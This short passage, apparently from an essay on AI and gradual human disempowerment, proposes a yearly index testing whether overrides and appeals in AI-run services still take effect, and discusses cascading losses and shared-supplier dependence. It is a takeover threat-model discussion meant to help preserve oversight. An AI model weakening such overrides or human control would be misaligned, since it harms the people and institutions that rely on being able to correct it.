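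A statistical office could test the same levers, such as overrides and appeals, in a random sample of public and private services every year, much as it tracks the prices of a fixed basket of goods. It could measure what fraction of overrides took effect and were still in force three months later, and how often an appeal changed a decision. A steady fall in these rates across hundreds of services would be stronger evidence of gradual disempowerment than a rise in AI use. The office would have to update the sample as new services appeared.

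Such an index would cover services one at a time, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one part of society to cause losses in others. They propose tracking AI's part in activities that convert one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. The index could also miss dependence on a shared supplier. If a hundred offices used the same AI system, each might pass its annual drill by borrowing experienced staff from the others, but they couldn't do this if they all had to switch the system off on the same day.
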